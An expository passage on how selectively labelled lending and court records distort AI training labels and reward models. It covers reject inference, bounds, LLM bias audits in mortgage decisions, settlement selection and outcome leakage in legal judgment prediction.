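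Conditional approvals cause a similar problem. If a lender approves a loan subject to a satisfactory appraisal and the appraisal falls short, the lender records a denial, but if the applicant withdraws before meeting the condition, the lender records a withdrawal. If an applicant ignores a request for missing documents and the lender sends a formal notice of refusal, the lender may record either a denial (code 3) or a file closed for incompleteness (code 5). A dataset builder can remove some of these cases by dropping denials whose only stated reason is an incomplete application. The reason field must stay out of the model's input because it reads "not applicable" for applications the lender didn't deny, which would reveal the outcome.

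The file also lacks much of what the lender knew. To protect applicants' privacy, CFPB's *Disclosure of Loan-Level HMDA Data* (2019) removes the credit score, the result from the lender's automated underwriting software, the exact dates, the property's address, the loan officer's identifier and any free-text denial reasons. It rounds loan amounts and property values, and groups ages and many debt-to-income ratios into bands. Lenders never report savings or length of employment. Two applicants who look identical in the file may therefore have very different credit scores, and so reasonably have opposite labels.

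The fields listed in CFPB's *Public HMDA* documentation don't include repayment, so anyone who wants to use repayment as a target has to link the approved loans to another source.

### The missing outcomes of refused applicants

Statisticians call this problem *selective labels*. Let *D* be 1 if the lender approves an applicant and 0 otherwise, and let *Y\** be 1 if the applicant would default when given the loan. The archive contains

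Y = Y\* if D = 1, and nothing if D = 0

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that a model trained on such data estimates P(Y\* = 1 | X, D = 1), where *X* is the recorded facts about an applicant. This is the risk among people whom a lender had already judged safe enough. A lender deciding on a new application needs P(Y\* = 1 | X), the risk among all applicants with the same recorded facts.

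Suppose 1,000 people apply, the lender approves 600, and 60 of those default. The default rate among approved borrowers is 10%. If *d* of the 400 refused applicants would have defaulted, the rate for everyone is

(60 + d) / 1,000, with d anywhere from 0 to 400

It can therefore lie anywhere from 6% to 46%. The width of that range equals the share of applicants the lender refused, so a larger file with the same proportions would not narrow it. If we assume that lenders do no worse than chance, so that refused applicants are at least as risky as approved ones, the lower end rises to 10% and the upper end does not change.

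A reward model trained on the 600 loans will score any application. Its scores for the kinds of people the lender refused are extrapolations, and testing on held-out loans can't show how accurate those scores are because the held-out loans also went to approved applicants.

The problem got its name from research on bail. A judge finds out whether a defendant would commit another offence or miss court only if the judge releases that defendant. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues formalised this in 2017 because they wanted to know whether an algorithm could make better release decisions than judges, but they had no such outcomes for the defendants judges had kept in jail.

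### Why reweighting can fail

The usual correction gives more weight to approved applicants who resemble the refused ones. Each approved loan counts 1 / P(D = 1 | X) times, where P(D = 1 | X) is the probability that an applicant with characteristics X is approved.

| Type | Applicants | Approved | Defaults | Weight per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 500 | 400 | 20 | 1.25 |
| Self-employed | 500 | 200 | 40 | 2.5 |

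The corrected default rate is (20 × 1.25 + 40 × 2.5) / 1,000 = 12.5%. This is right if the refused employees would have defaulted as often as the approved employees, and likewise for the self-employed. But reweighting can adjust only for information in the dataset. If the lender used credit scores that the dataset lacks, refused applicants of each type might have defaulted twice as often as approved ones. Then 10 refused employees and 120 refused self-employed people would have defaulted, and the true rate would be 19%.

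Weighting also requires every kind of applicant to have had some chance of approval. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that this condition rarely holds when experts decide, because outcomes are never observed for the cases that experts find easiest to refuse. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release, so weighting other defendants cannot represent them. A very small chance of approval is almost as bad. If a group of 1,000 applicants includes 100 of some type and the lender approves only one of them, that loan represents all 100, and whether the borrower defaults changes the estimated default rate for the whole group by ten percentage points. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, note that decisions based on a threshold produce this situation, and lenders often use cut-off scores.

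### Filling in the blanks

Credit analysts have long used methods called *reject inference*. In a common version, the analyst fits a risk model to the approved loans, uses it to assign outcomes to the refused applicants at the predicted rates, and then refits the model to all applicants. Since the first model probably understates the risk of refused applicants, analysts often multiply its predictions for them by a factor. In the example above, a factor of one gives an overall default rate of 12.5%, a factor of two 19%, and a factor of three 25.5%. The analyst cannot tell from the lender's own records which factor is right.

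Some lenders instead buy credit-bureau data to see how refused applicants handled loans they got elsewhere. This adds real information, but only about applicants whom another lender accepted, perhaps on different terms.

Chang and Wiens developed a more elaborate way of assigning *pseudo-labels*, the model's own estimates used as training labels. Their subject was medicine, where datasets often record untested patients as healthy. The equivalent in lending would be to record every refused applicant as someone who didn't repay. Translated to loans, their method predicts a probability of repayment *p*, using an estimate *a* of each applicant's chance of approval:

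loss = L(q, p) + q · L(label, p · a)

Here *L* is the cross-entropy, and *q* is the real outcome for approved applicants and the model's previous estimate for refused ones. The label is 1 only for applicants who were approved and repaid the loan. For a refused applicant, the second term is −q · log(1 − p · a). With *p* = 0.8, this term is 1.27*q* if similar people usually get approval (*a* = 0.9) and 0.08*q* if they seldom do (*a* = 0.1). The method therefore lowers the estimate for a refused applicant who resembles approved ones, and gives a refusal less weight when the lender refuses nearly everyone of that type.

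When *a* is zero, the second term is also zero and the model's initial guess does not change. The method also assumes that the recorded facts are enough to predict the outcome, and that group membership affects who gets a label but not the outcome. On simulated data and hospital sepsis data, the method reduced differences in performance between groups without lowering the AUC. Mortgage data without credit scores would violate its main assumption.

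De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed learning from cases on which experts agree. They train a model to predict the human decision, accept the experts' judgment as the outcome where the predicted chance of a label falls below 5%, and then reweight the remaining cases. They tried this on 83,311 calls to a child-maltreatment hotline, where staff learn what happens to a child only if they open an investigation. The method made little difference on the real data, which contained few confident refusals. It helped a lot on partly artificial data where the experts were right by design, but the improvement appeared only when the test included cases the experts had screened out.

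In lending, a consistent refusal is weak evidence that a particular applicant would default. A default costs the lender far more than a repaid loan earns, so a lender may sensibly refuse every applicant with a 30% risk of default. Recording them all as defaulters would be wrong for 70% of them.

Experts can also agree because they share a prejudice. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, a longer study by De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), infers agreement when only one expert saw each case. It does this by checking whether a prediction rests on many experts' past decisions or just a few. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that the data alone can't show whether the experts agree because they are right. If every lender avoided the same neighbourhood, this method would label its residents as bad risks.

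### Comparing lenient and strict deciders

Some decision-makers approve more often than others, as patent examiners do, and the bail researchers used this difference to test algorithms against judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 70 of a similar 100. An algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 90 by risk and removes the 20 riskiest. The outcomes of the other 70 are on record, so researchers can compare their rate of new offences with that of the strict judge's 70. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) reports that algorithms beat some judges on this test. The test can't assess an algorithm that would release any of the ten defendants the lenient judge detained.

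Chen and colleagues recast the idea as an *instrumental variable*, something that changes the decision but has no other connection to the outcome. The instrument *Z* is the person who decides. Deciders must differ in their approval rates, and their assignment must be unrelated to applicants' unrecorded risk. Under one more condition, the default rate among applicants with recorded facts *X* is

P(Y\* = 1 | X) = Cov(D·Y, Z | X) / Cov(D, Z | X)

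With two loan officers, this is the difference in defaults divided by the difference in approvals. Suppose each officer receives 1,000 applications at random. The strict one approves 600, of which 60 default, and the lenient one approves 700, of which 85 default. The extra 100 approvals brought 25 extra defaults, so the formula gives a default rate of 25% for all applicants.

The extra condition is that, among applicants whose files look alike, the gap between the officers' approval rates must be unrelated to true risk. The 100 extra borrowers would then have to represent all applicants. That is unlikely if both officers are competent, since they will agree on the safest and riskiest applicants and disagree about those in between. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would, the 25% figure requires that 55% of the 300 people both officers refuse would default, which no record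 can confirm. Chen and colleagues call the assumptions needed for an exact answer too strong.

The public mortgage file identifies the lender but not the loan officer, and applicants choose their lender. Someone with a poor credit history may go to a lender known for approving such applicants, so applicants can't be treated as randomly assigned to lenders.

### Accepting a range instead of a number

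If the extra condition fails, random assignment still narrows the range of possible default rates. The lenient officer's file is consistent with a default rate from 8.5% to 38.5%, and the strict officer's with one from 6% to 46%. Both files describe the same population, so the true rate must lie in both ranges, which here means between 8.5% and 38.5%. Economists call this *partial identification*. Chen and colleagues derive the tightest such bounds and train a classifier to minimize its worst-case excess error within them.

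A builder could use the bounds when designing a reward. If a loan breaks even at a default risk of 20%, a type of applicant with a range of 5% to 15% should clearly be approved. A range of 8.5% to 38.5% includes the break-even point, so a model should probably get no reward for either answer.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, extend this approach to the balance between accuracy and fairness. They compare every possible decision rule by its error rate in each of two groups and by the gap in how it treats them. When no possible set of missing outcomes would make the existing rule efficient, they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the refused applicants would have done.

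This result makes no assumption about how the lender chose whom to approve, but it applies only when errors are wrong yes-or-no predictions and fairness means equal approval rates, which can be calculated without knowing who would have repaid. For other measures, Liu and colleagues get an exact answer only by making the same two assumptions as reweighting, that the recorded facts explain the selection and that everyone had a real chance of approval. Their October 2026 draft has no empirical application yet.

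### Approving some refused applicants at random

The most direct remedy is for the lender to approve a few applicants it would normally refuse. Suppose the lender in the first example picks 20 of its 400 refused applicants at random, lends to them, and sees six default. The estimated default rate for the refused group is 30%, with a 95% interval from about 12% to 54%. For all 1,000 applicants, the estimate is 18% and the range shrinks from 6–46% to about 11–28%. A million extra records with outcomes only for approved applicants could not narrow the range this much without an assumption about what the lender saw.

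The six defaults lose the lender money and damage the borrowers' credit. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) works out when such experiments are profitable for a group of indistinguishable applicants. A repaid loan earns 1 − *c*, a default costs *c*, and a refusal earns nothing, so with *c* = 0.8 the lender breaks even at an 80% repayment rate. If the lender values early profits more than later ones, the best policy starts lenient, because each outcome also provides information. It becomes stricter as evidence accumulates, and if results are poor enough it stops lending to the group for good, after which nobody collects the evidence that might show the decision was a mistake.

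If only the long-run average matters, the best policy never reduces anyone's chance of approval to zero. Wei relates this to earlier work by Kilbertus and colleagues, who showed that learning from a lender with a fixed cut-off can leave later policies permanently worse than they could be, while learning from one that gives every applicant some chance of approval can recover the best policy. A language model trained on an old archive can't test such approvals itself, because a lender has to make the loans.

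### Language models as loan officers

Several groups have tested how language models judge mortgage applications, mostly without training them on lenders' decisions. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, took real HMDA applications, added invented credit scores and a stated race, and asked eight commercial and open models for a recommendation. Black applicants needed credit scores about 52 points higher than otherwise identical white applicants to be approved equally often. With the main model, GPT-4 Turbo, the approval gap was 8.5 percentage points for applicants with average scores and 13.3 for those with low scores. Names and cities that suggested an applicant's race also produced gaps.

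When Bowen and colleagues left race out, the model's suggested interest rates tracked those of real lenders and helped to predict late payment, even after accounting for the rate the lender had charged. This suggests that a language model can learn something useful about credit risk from its general training. They also found similar rates of late payment among Black and white borrowers, and argue that the models' racial gaps therefore make no commercial sense. But their payment records cover only approved loans, so the similar averages don't show whether lenders held both groups to the same standard, or how often refused applicants would have paid late.

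Agarwal and colleagues took 8,373 applications that lenders had denied in neighbourhoods with large minority populations. They copied each one, replacing the neighbourhood's details with those of a mostly white area with similar relative income in the same metropolitan region. Neither version stated anyone's race. Three of the four small open models denied the originals more often than the copies. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where one model denied 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the copies.

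The fourth model, Mistral-7B, denied both versions about equally often but gave different reasons. When it denied both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it cited the uninformative reason "other" for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the copies. An audit that counted only approvals would not have detected this difference.

The effect of training on financial material is less clear. One of the models, a version of Llama adapted for finance, had an average gap in denials of 8.8 points, compared with 12.0 for the general-purpose version. But it was more likely to cite insufficient cash and poor credit history for minority neighbourhoods, even though the prompt contained no credit history. *Accept or Deny?* (2025) tested models on loan data from several countries and found that the only finance-tuned model had the largest gender disparity in the Ghanaian data.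 It also found that showing models eight worked examples could introduce large disparities. A single finance-tuned model is weak evidence about fine-tuning in general, but the result for worked examples fits the concern that past decisions carry bias.

Instructions to be fair have had mixed results. Adding "use no bias" to the prompt eliminated the approval gap that Bowen and colleagues found and cut the interest-rate gap from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. Agarwal and colleagues told their models to ignore the neighbourhood, which roughly halved the gap for one model and slightly increased it for another. A stated race is probably easier to disregard than a neighbourhood statistic. Agarwal and colleagues also put their instructions in a format that the models weren't trained on, which may have made the instructions less effective. And because HMDA lacks credit scores, their models had unusually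 little other information to use, so the gaps may be larger than they would be with a complete application.

### How past discrimination enters the reward

In 2023, lenders denied 16.6% of Black applicants for standard home-purchase loans and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants. Researchers disagree about how much of the difference reflects unequal treatment. Agarwal and colleagues cite an analysis in which disparities persisted after accounting for credit score, income, debt and loan size. Bowen and colleagues cite two studies of confidential HMDA data that attribute most of the gap in approvals to such factors. Both findings can be true if these factors explain most but not all of the gap.

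A model trained on the public file would reproduce the whole gap either way. Because the file lacks credit scores, anything correlated with them helps predict the decision, including the racial make-up of the neighbourhood. The model would learn to give lower scores to applicants from minority neighbourhoods even if every lender had been fair, and it would apply that penalty to residents with excellent credit.

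The form of the reward can widen disparities in lenders' decisions. Suppose that, among applicants with equal prospects of repaying, lenders approved 60% from one neighbourhood and 40% from another. Supervised training on these decisions leads a model towards approval probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, which reproduces the lenders' gap. Suppose instead that reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for matching the recorded decision and 0 otherwise. The average reward is 0.6 for answering "approve" in the first neighbourhood or "deny" in the second, and 0.4 for the opposite answers. The model therefore gets the highest reward by approving everyone in the first neighbourhood and nobody in the second, which widens the gap in approval rates from 20 percentage points to 100.

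Using repayment instead of approval as the label removes the lender's decision from it, but repayment is recorded only for applicants the lender approved. If lenders approved only the strongest applicants from one group, the data would make that group look safer than it is. If they approved almost nobody from a group, the model would have to predict that group's repayment from other people's loans. Worse loan terms can also cause defaults, so a group that lenders overcharged may look riskier.

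The stated reasons for denial have similar problems as labels, though they may seem more informative. Agarwal and colleagues cite evidence that lenders, too, give "other" as the reason more often for applicants of colour than for comparable white applicants. Rewarding a model for matching those reasons would teach it to give applicants of colour vague reasons more often.

### Building fairness into the reward model

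In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) try to keep such skews out of the reward model so that they don't reach the language model it trains. They train reward models under one of three fairness constraints, and prove that fairness in the reward carries over to a model fine-tuned with it, with some loss of accuracy. In their experiments, the method reduced bias and harmful output in several language models while maintaining or improving quality.

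The choice of fairness constraint determines what data the builder needs. *Demographic parity* requires equal treatment of groups on average, and *counterfactual fairness* requires that an applicant's score stay the same if only their group changed. Neither definition refers to repayment. *Equalized odds* requires equal treatment of groups among people who would repay, and separately among those who would default. Checking this requires the outcomes of refused applicants, which the archive lacks. A builder who used the lender's decision in place of those outcomes would only be checking that the model treats groups alike among the people past lenders approved, and could certify a model that copies the lenders' discrimination.

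Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, score a model's written reasoning instead of its decisions. They had GPT-4o-mini label 255,000 steps of reasoning as biased or unbiased, and trained a small reward model on the labels. The labels matched human judgments 75% of the time, compared with 88% agreement between humans. The reward model doesn't change the decision-making model. That model answers the same question many times, and each answer gets a vote with weight proportional to

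exp( r / τ )

where *r* is the average fairness score of its reasoning and τ controls how much fairness counts. Suppose two answers say "deny" with scores of 0.5 and one says "approve" with a score of 0.9. With τ = 1, the denials win by 2 to 1.49. With τ = 0.2, the approval wins by 7.4 to 2.

When used to predict whether defendants would reoffend, the method reduced the gap in false alarms between African American and white defendants by 25% to 75% without losing accuracy. It also narrowed gaps in content moderation and in screening job candidates. Hall and colleagues didn't test it on loans, where biased reasoning may be harder to spot. Agarwal and colleagues' finance model cited credit history as a reason against an applicant, which looked like ordinary underwriting. The application contained no credit history, but a reward model would have to compare the reason with the application to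 detect this.

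## Court rulings and the disputes that never reach judgment

Courts explain their decisions in writing, so their rulings seem to offer richer training material than a loan file or a conference's decision on a paper. But most disputes end without a ruling on who was right. Some people with a grievance never sue. When someone does sue, the defendant may fail to respond and lose by default, the court may dismiss the claim on a procedural ground, or the two sides may *settle* by agreeing on terms to end the case. Judges decide many of the remaining cases on written motions, without a trial.

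Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025), put the settlement rate at around two-thirds in the United States and often at 20% or lower elsewhere. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026), sampled 102,721 civil cases from 12 US states and coded only 34% as settlements, with 44% as losses for the plaintiff (the party who sues) and 22% as wins. Their coding rule may explain part of the gap, because they counted a settlement only when the record identified one and treated a dismissal that ended the case as a loss. If the parties settled privately and had the case dismissed without mentioning the deal, a plaintiff who was paid in full would be coded as having lost.

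### Why clear cases tend to settle

Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that the disputes that reach judgment are not a random sample of all disputes. In their model, each dispute is a point on a line, such as how carelessly a driver behaved. The law sets a standard somewhere on that line, and the plaintiff wins if the driver's conduct was worse than the standard. Each side estimates where the case lies, with some error, and works out the probability that the plaintiff would win. The case goes to trial if

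P(plaintiff's estimate) − P(defendant's estimate) > (C − S) / J

Here *J* is the damages at stake, *C* is what the two sides together would spend on a trial, and *S* is what they would spend on settling.

Suppose the damages are $100,000, and each side would spend $20,000 on a trial or $5,000 on a settlement. The parties then go to trial only if their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning differ by more than 30 percentage points. In a close case, the plaintiff might place the driver's conduct exactly on the legal standard, which gives a 50% chance of winning. If the defendant's estimate of that conduct is one standard error lower, the defendant puts the chance at 16%, a gap of 34 points. The plaintiff won't accept less than $35,000 and the defendant won't pay more than $31,000, so they go to trial.

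Now suppose the driver was clearly reckless. The plaintiff's estimate is three standard errors above the legal standard and the defendant's is two above it. They disagree about the facts as much as before, but they now put the plaintiff's chance of winning at 99.9% and 97.7%. Any payment between about $85,000 and $113,000 leaves both better off than a trial, so they settle.

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects an archive. Two legal systems each have 1,000 disputes, and the courts judge 5% of the clear cases and 50% of the close ones.

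| | Law favours plaintiffs | Law favours defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Clear wins for the plaintiff | 700 | 100 |
| Clear wins for the defendant | 100 | 700 |
| Close cases with even odds | 200 | 200 |
| Plaintiffs' win rate if courts judged every dispute | 80% | 20% |
| Disputes that courts judge | 140 | 140 |
| **Plaintiffs' win rate in the archive** | **61%** | **39%** |

If every clear case settled, both archives would show a 50% win rate, and we could learn nothing from it about the law or the quality of the claims. Close cases make up 71% of the judged cases but only 20% of all disputes, so a model trained on these rulings would get few of the easy examples that show what the rules normally require, and many in which a good lawyer could have argued either side. As with selective labels in lending, the missing outcomes don't exist anywhere, but here the parties decide which cases never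 reach judgment.

### How well the theory has held up

The weakest part of Priest and Klein's theory is its prediction that plaintiffs will win about half of all trials when both sides have the same amount at stake. The 50% figure holds exactly only in the limit, as the parties' estimates become perfectly accurate and the share of cases going to trial falls to zero. Priest and Klein thought the United States was close to that limit because only about 1% of cases went to trial. They assumed the other 99% settled, but judges end many cases by ruling on motions.

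A second objection is that one side often has information the other lacks. A surgeon, for example, often knows better than the patient whether an operation went wrong because of a mistake. If surgeons who made mistakes accept settlement offers and the others refuse, patients will lose most trials, even if most complaints are justified. Steven Shavell proved in 1996 that models of this kind can produce any win rate, and Gelbach (2016) showed the same for a generalised version of Priest and Klein's model.

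The broader claim, that judged cases are unrepresentative, has much better support. Klerman and Lee regard Studdert and Mello's study of medical malpractice files as perhaps the best test, because experts reviewed the settled claims as well as the litigated ones. Of the claims that involved a medical error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of those that didn't. But selection isn't universal. In New York City contingency-fee cases, where the lawyer takes a share of the payout, settlements had almost the same average and distribution as the expected value of trial awards.

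Win rates also carry more information than Priest and Klein believed. Siegelman and Donohue expected weaker employment discrimination claims in recessions, when people who lose a job have more reason to sue, and found that plaintiffs won fewer trials then. This fits the example above, where the two archives still differed by 22 points because some clear cases reached judgment. *Toward a taxonomy of disputes* found that the full model fitted four of six types of case. The strength and direction of settlement's effect vary with the kind of dispute, so a dataset builder can't correct for it with one formula.

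Lera and colleagues trained a model to forecast each case's outcome from its filings, and measured its uncertainty by how evenly it spread its probability over win, loss and settlement. Only about a quarter of the documents with the most predictable outcomes came from cases that settled, compared with more than half of those with low to intermediate uncertainty and about a third of the most uncertain. Part of this pattern follows from the measure, since the most confident forecasts are usually of a win or a loss. Many clear cases probably end in default or early dismissal instead of settlement. They remain in the archive as easy examples, but a default judgment may show only that the defendant did not respond.

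### What "won" can mean

A judge rules on a particular question at a particular stage of a case, called the case's *procedural posture*, so a party can win one ruling and later lose the case.

| Ruling | What the court has decided | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to dismiss the claim | The claim would be valid if the plaintiff's allegations were true | Whether they are true |
| Refuses summary judgment (a decision without trial) | The evidence leaves a real dispute about an important fact | Who is right about that fact |
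| Judgment after trial | One side has proved its case or failed to | Whether an appeal will succeed |
| Affirms on appeal | The lower decision contains no error that requires changing it | Whether the appeal judges would have decided the same way themselves |
| Remands the case | The lower court or agency must decide again | The result |

A label of 1 for a plaintiff who survives a motion to dismiss is a stage label, like some in the patent archive. Spangher and colleagues encountered the problem of stage labels when they collected rulings from twelve areas of law, including disability benefits, trademarks and employment discrimination. They left the rulings out of their main results, arguing that a court applies law to facts and doesn't express a preference about a creative work. In two of the areas, a 1 meant that the government agency's decision had stood, and one of their prompts gave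 the meaning of these labels backwards until they corrected it.

A manual check of 60 cases, 20 from each of three groups, found that about a fifth of the labels in one group were wrong, usually because the labelling program had mixed up "granted" and "denied", attributed the motion to the wrong party, or counted a temporary halt as an outcome. Relabelling all 11,177 rulings in one group then revealed 1,139 false positives and 164 cases where the old label gave the wrong winner.

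| New category | Rulings |
|---|---|
| Defendant wins | 3,586 |
| Mixed result | 2,982 |
| Plaintiff's claim survives | 2,071 |
| Plaintiff wins | 1,494 |
| Procedural only | 1,042 |

The cleaned dataset excludes mixed and procedural rulings and labels both surviving claims and outright wins as 1. The cleaner labels made outcomes easier to predict, raising the AUC of a fine-tuned language model from 0.771 to 0.797 and that of a word-frequency model from 0.724 to 0.742. However, 58% of the positives still show only that the case could continue.

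Posture alone predicted the outcome with an AUC of about 0.61. Spangher and colleagues removed this advantage by including equal numbers of wins and losses within each posture. They also removed litigants who represented themselves, so the remaining data provide little evidence about how courts treat people without lawyers. In one group, these litigants won 3.9% of their cases, compared with 14% for the others, and a model could usually recognise them from the facts even after the researchers deleted the phrase that identified them.

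A model can also take a shortcut by recognising repeat litigants. In one tribunal's data, a model reached an AUC of 0.759 when the same petitioners (the parties bringing the cases) appeared in both the training and test data, but 0.625 when each petitioner appeared in only one of the two. About half of the model's advantage over chance had therefore come from recognising the petitioner.

### Facts that the judge wrote afterwards

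Most research on *legal judgment prediction*, which tries to forecast rulings from descriptions of cases, takes those descriptions from the rulings themselves. *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) points out that this can't work as forecasting, because the facts in a judgment are the ones the judge accepted after hearing the evidence. They usually become final only when the judge decides the case.

A warehouse worker might claim unfair dismissal, stating on her claim form that the company fired her two days after she reported a broken forklift. If she loses, the judge may find that she had received two written warnings and that her report did not influence the manager. Both documents describe the same events, but the judgment also contains the judge's conclusion about why she was fired.

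Spangher and colleagues' first dataset had a cruder form of the problem. A model trained on its roughly 91,000 rows reached an AUC of about 0.818, but the program that extracted the facts had also copied verdicts, damages and awards of back pay. Between 17% and 22% of the opinions in each group were written after the result, for example in disputes over who should pay the legal fees.

They rebuilt the dataset, had a second language model try to name the winner from the extracted facts, and revised the extraction until this check found no real leaks. A simple word-frequency model still found leaks, because standard phrases about settlements and remands, though harmless in any one case, predict the outcome across thousands of cases.

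The extraction model also introduced a leak. Some source documents were agreed remands, short forms in which the parties agreed to send a case back for another decision. These forms contained no facts, so the model invented some from a template. In the hand-checked sample, 5 of 20 summaries were invented this way, and 4 of those 5 had a positive label. Spangher and colleagues removed the 2,639 rows that came from very short documents or agreed remands; 94% of these rows were positive. The word-frequency model's AUC then fell from 0.740 to 0.719, while the large model's fell only from 0.784 to 0.782.

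Even accurate facts can reveal the outcome through their tone. A model that used only the framing of the facts scored between 0.551 and 0.627 across the three groups. It did best on rulings after trial, where the judge had written the findings after deciding, scoring 0.718 in one group and 0.656 in another. On motions to dismiss, where the facts come from the plaintiff's complaint, it scored 0.573 and 0.538 in the same two groups.

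Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) tested how much such wording matters in the UK Employment Tribunal in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*. Their data cover 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments. A language model used each judgment to write a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts. The tested models read these and predicted a win, a loss or another outcome. The study measures performance by macro-F1. For each outcome, this score combines the share of the model's predictions that are correct with the share of actual cases it finds, then averages the results equally across the three outcomes. A perfect score is 100.

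| Model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Three-word phrases, all included | 62.27 |
| Only 200 phrases flagged as revealing the outcome | 56.07 |
| Trained on everything, flagged phrases removed from the test | 60.85 |
| Flagged phrases removed before training | 61.62 |
| Legal specialists given the same summaries | about 51 |

The 200 phrases were 4% of the vocabulary, yet a model given only those phrases still beat the specialists. Watson and colleagues also emphasise that removing the phrases before training lowered the score by less than a point. They conclude that a model can learn a genuine legal signal from cleaned judgments.

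The list of phrases is too unreliable to support either result firmly. A language model drew it up and, on a sample of 30 phrases, agreed with a law professor only 53% of the time about whether a phrase revealed the outcome. One flagged phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", resembles the name of a type of claim, which a claimant would know before the hearing. The 200-phrase model may therefore have used some legitimate information. The cleaned model may also have relied on revealing phrases that the list missed, which would explain why it lost so little.

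### Documents from before the decision

The safest way to keep the verdict out of a model's input is to use only documents that existed before the ruling. Medvedeva and Mcbride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, surveyed more than 150 papers and found that only about 7% actually predicted court decisions. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) also criticizes studies whose input text includes the verdict, saying these studies provide no evidence of real-world usefulness.

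The European Court of Human Rights is a common test case because it publishes both judgments and earlier documents. Many studies used parts of the final judgment as input. *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this from forecasting cases still before the court. According to Watson and colleagues' summary of the results, performance fell when the training documents came from before the judgment. *JURI SAYS* (Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues) describes an online system that forecasts from "communicated cases", which the court publishes early in the proceedings, often years before it decides. The public can compare each forecast with the eventual judgment.

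An early document also lacks evidence and arguments that the judges later considered, so the drop in performance can't all be attributed to leakage. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, warns that *JURI SAYS* works from a partial account for this reason. A fair comparison would need a complete case file from the day before the ruling, which few courts release.

Lera and colleagues come closest to that for ordinary lawsuits. They used 835,190 filings and orders, excluded everything dated on or after the final disposition, and tested their model on cases later than those it was trained on. It correctly predicted win, loss or settlement for 61% of documents, compared with 45% for always predicting settlement. When it gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%, it was right at least 95% of the time, but only about one document in twenty received such a forecast.

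Adding the text of the filings, the outcomes of similar earlier cases, and the records of judges and law firms raised forecast accuracy only from 58% to 61%, with no gain for the most uncertain cases. Among cases of the same length, forecasts also didn't become more certain as the case progressed. The remaining uncertainty may come from the law itself or from evidence that only the parties have, and the data can't separate the two.

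### Verdicts and sentences as rewards

Several recent systems use court outcomes directly in reinforcement learning, and Chinese criminal cases are the main source of data. A criminal judgment names the articles of law, the charge and the sentence, as well as which side won. The parties also can't settle most prosecutions privately. In one published example, the court convicted an attacker and sentenced him to five months even though the victim had accepted compensation and forgiven him.

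Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, collected judgments from 2024 to 2026 from China's public archive. They first fine-tuned models on 239,515 cases in which a larger model had written out four steps of reasoning, covering the facts, the law, the charge and the sentence. They then applied reinforcement learning to another 9,691 cases, with the reward

reward = 0.75 · legal result + 0.0625 · structure + 0.1875 · consistency

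The legal result combines a format check with scores for the articles, the charge and the sentence. For the articles it multiplies the share of the model's citations that were correct by the share of the court's citations that the model found. If the court cited two articles and the model names those two plus a wrong one, the score is 2/3 × 1 = 0.67. The sentence score falls with the relative error:

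sentence score = exp( −ξ · |predicted − actual| / actual )

With ξ = 3, the value used in testing, a prediction of 10 months scores 0.61 if the court imposed 12. The structure term gives reward based on whether the four steps are present and how long they are. The consistency term uses statistics from the training cases to score whether the articles fit the facts, the charge fits the articles, and the sentence is typical for that charge.

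The table shows results for a three-billion-parameter model on 20,396 held-out cases. The first two columns are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Training | Articles | Charge | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.451 | 0.382 | 0.114 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.873 | 0.847 | 0.391 |
| Fine-tuning, then reward for outcomes only | 0.896 | 0.869 | 0.454 |
| Fine-tuning, then the full method | 0.929 | 0.921 | 0.536 |

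Supervised fine-tuning produced most of the improvement in articles and charges, while reinforcement learning mattered more for sentences. A sentence score of 0.536 corresponds to missing a 12-month sentence by about two and a half months. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger general model, scored about 0.51 without training on these cases.

The task is easier than a judge's because the facts come from the judgments. In the assault case, they already include the official grade of each injury, which largely determines the range of possible sentences. Every example also involves a conviction, and the formula could not score an acquittal because it divides by the actual sentence. A model trained this way learns how courts punish the people they convict, but gets no practice in deciding whether the prosecution has proved its case.

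Kang and colleagues recognise that a model might predict the court's sentence correctly but give irrelevant reasoning, especially since the larger model that wrote the training examples could see the court's decision. Their best check used 500 cases in which legal collaborators changed one decisive fact, such as the quantity of drugs. A seven-billion-parameter model changed its answer in the legally expected direction 83% of the time after the full training, compared with 61% after supervised fine-tuning and 43% before any training. This shows that the model responds to the right facts. Kang and colleagues also take it as evidence that the written reasoning drives the prediction, but a model that linked drug quantities directly to sentences and ignored its own reasoning would pass too.

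*LegalEvolver* (2026) applies similar rewards to a model that can use tools while it works on a case. Its reinforcement learning stage used only 1,448 cases, from two existing Chinese datasets. The reward adds marks from written rubrics to scores for articles, charges and prison terms. Removing the rubric marks lowered the reported scores by 1.2 to 1.9 points, so most of the performance seems to come from the court's outcomes and the earlier fine-tuning.

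### Reward models that ignore who won

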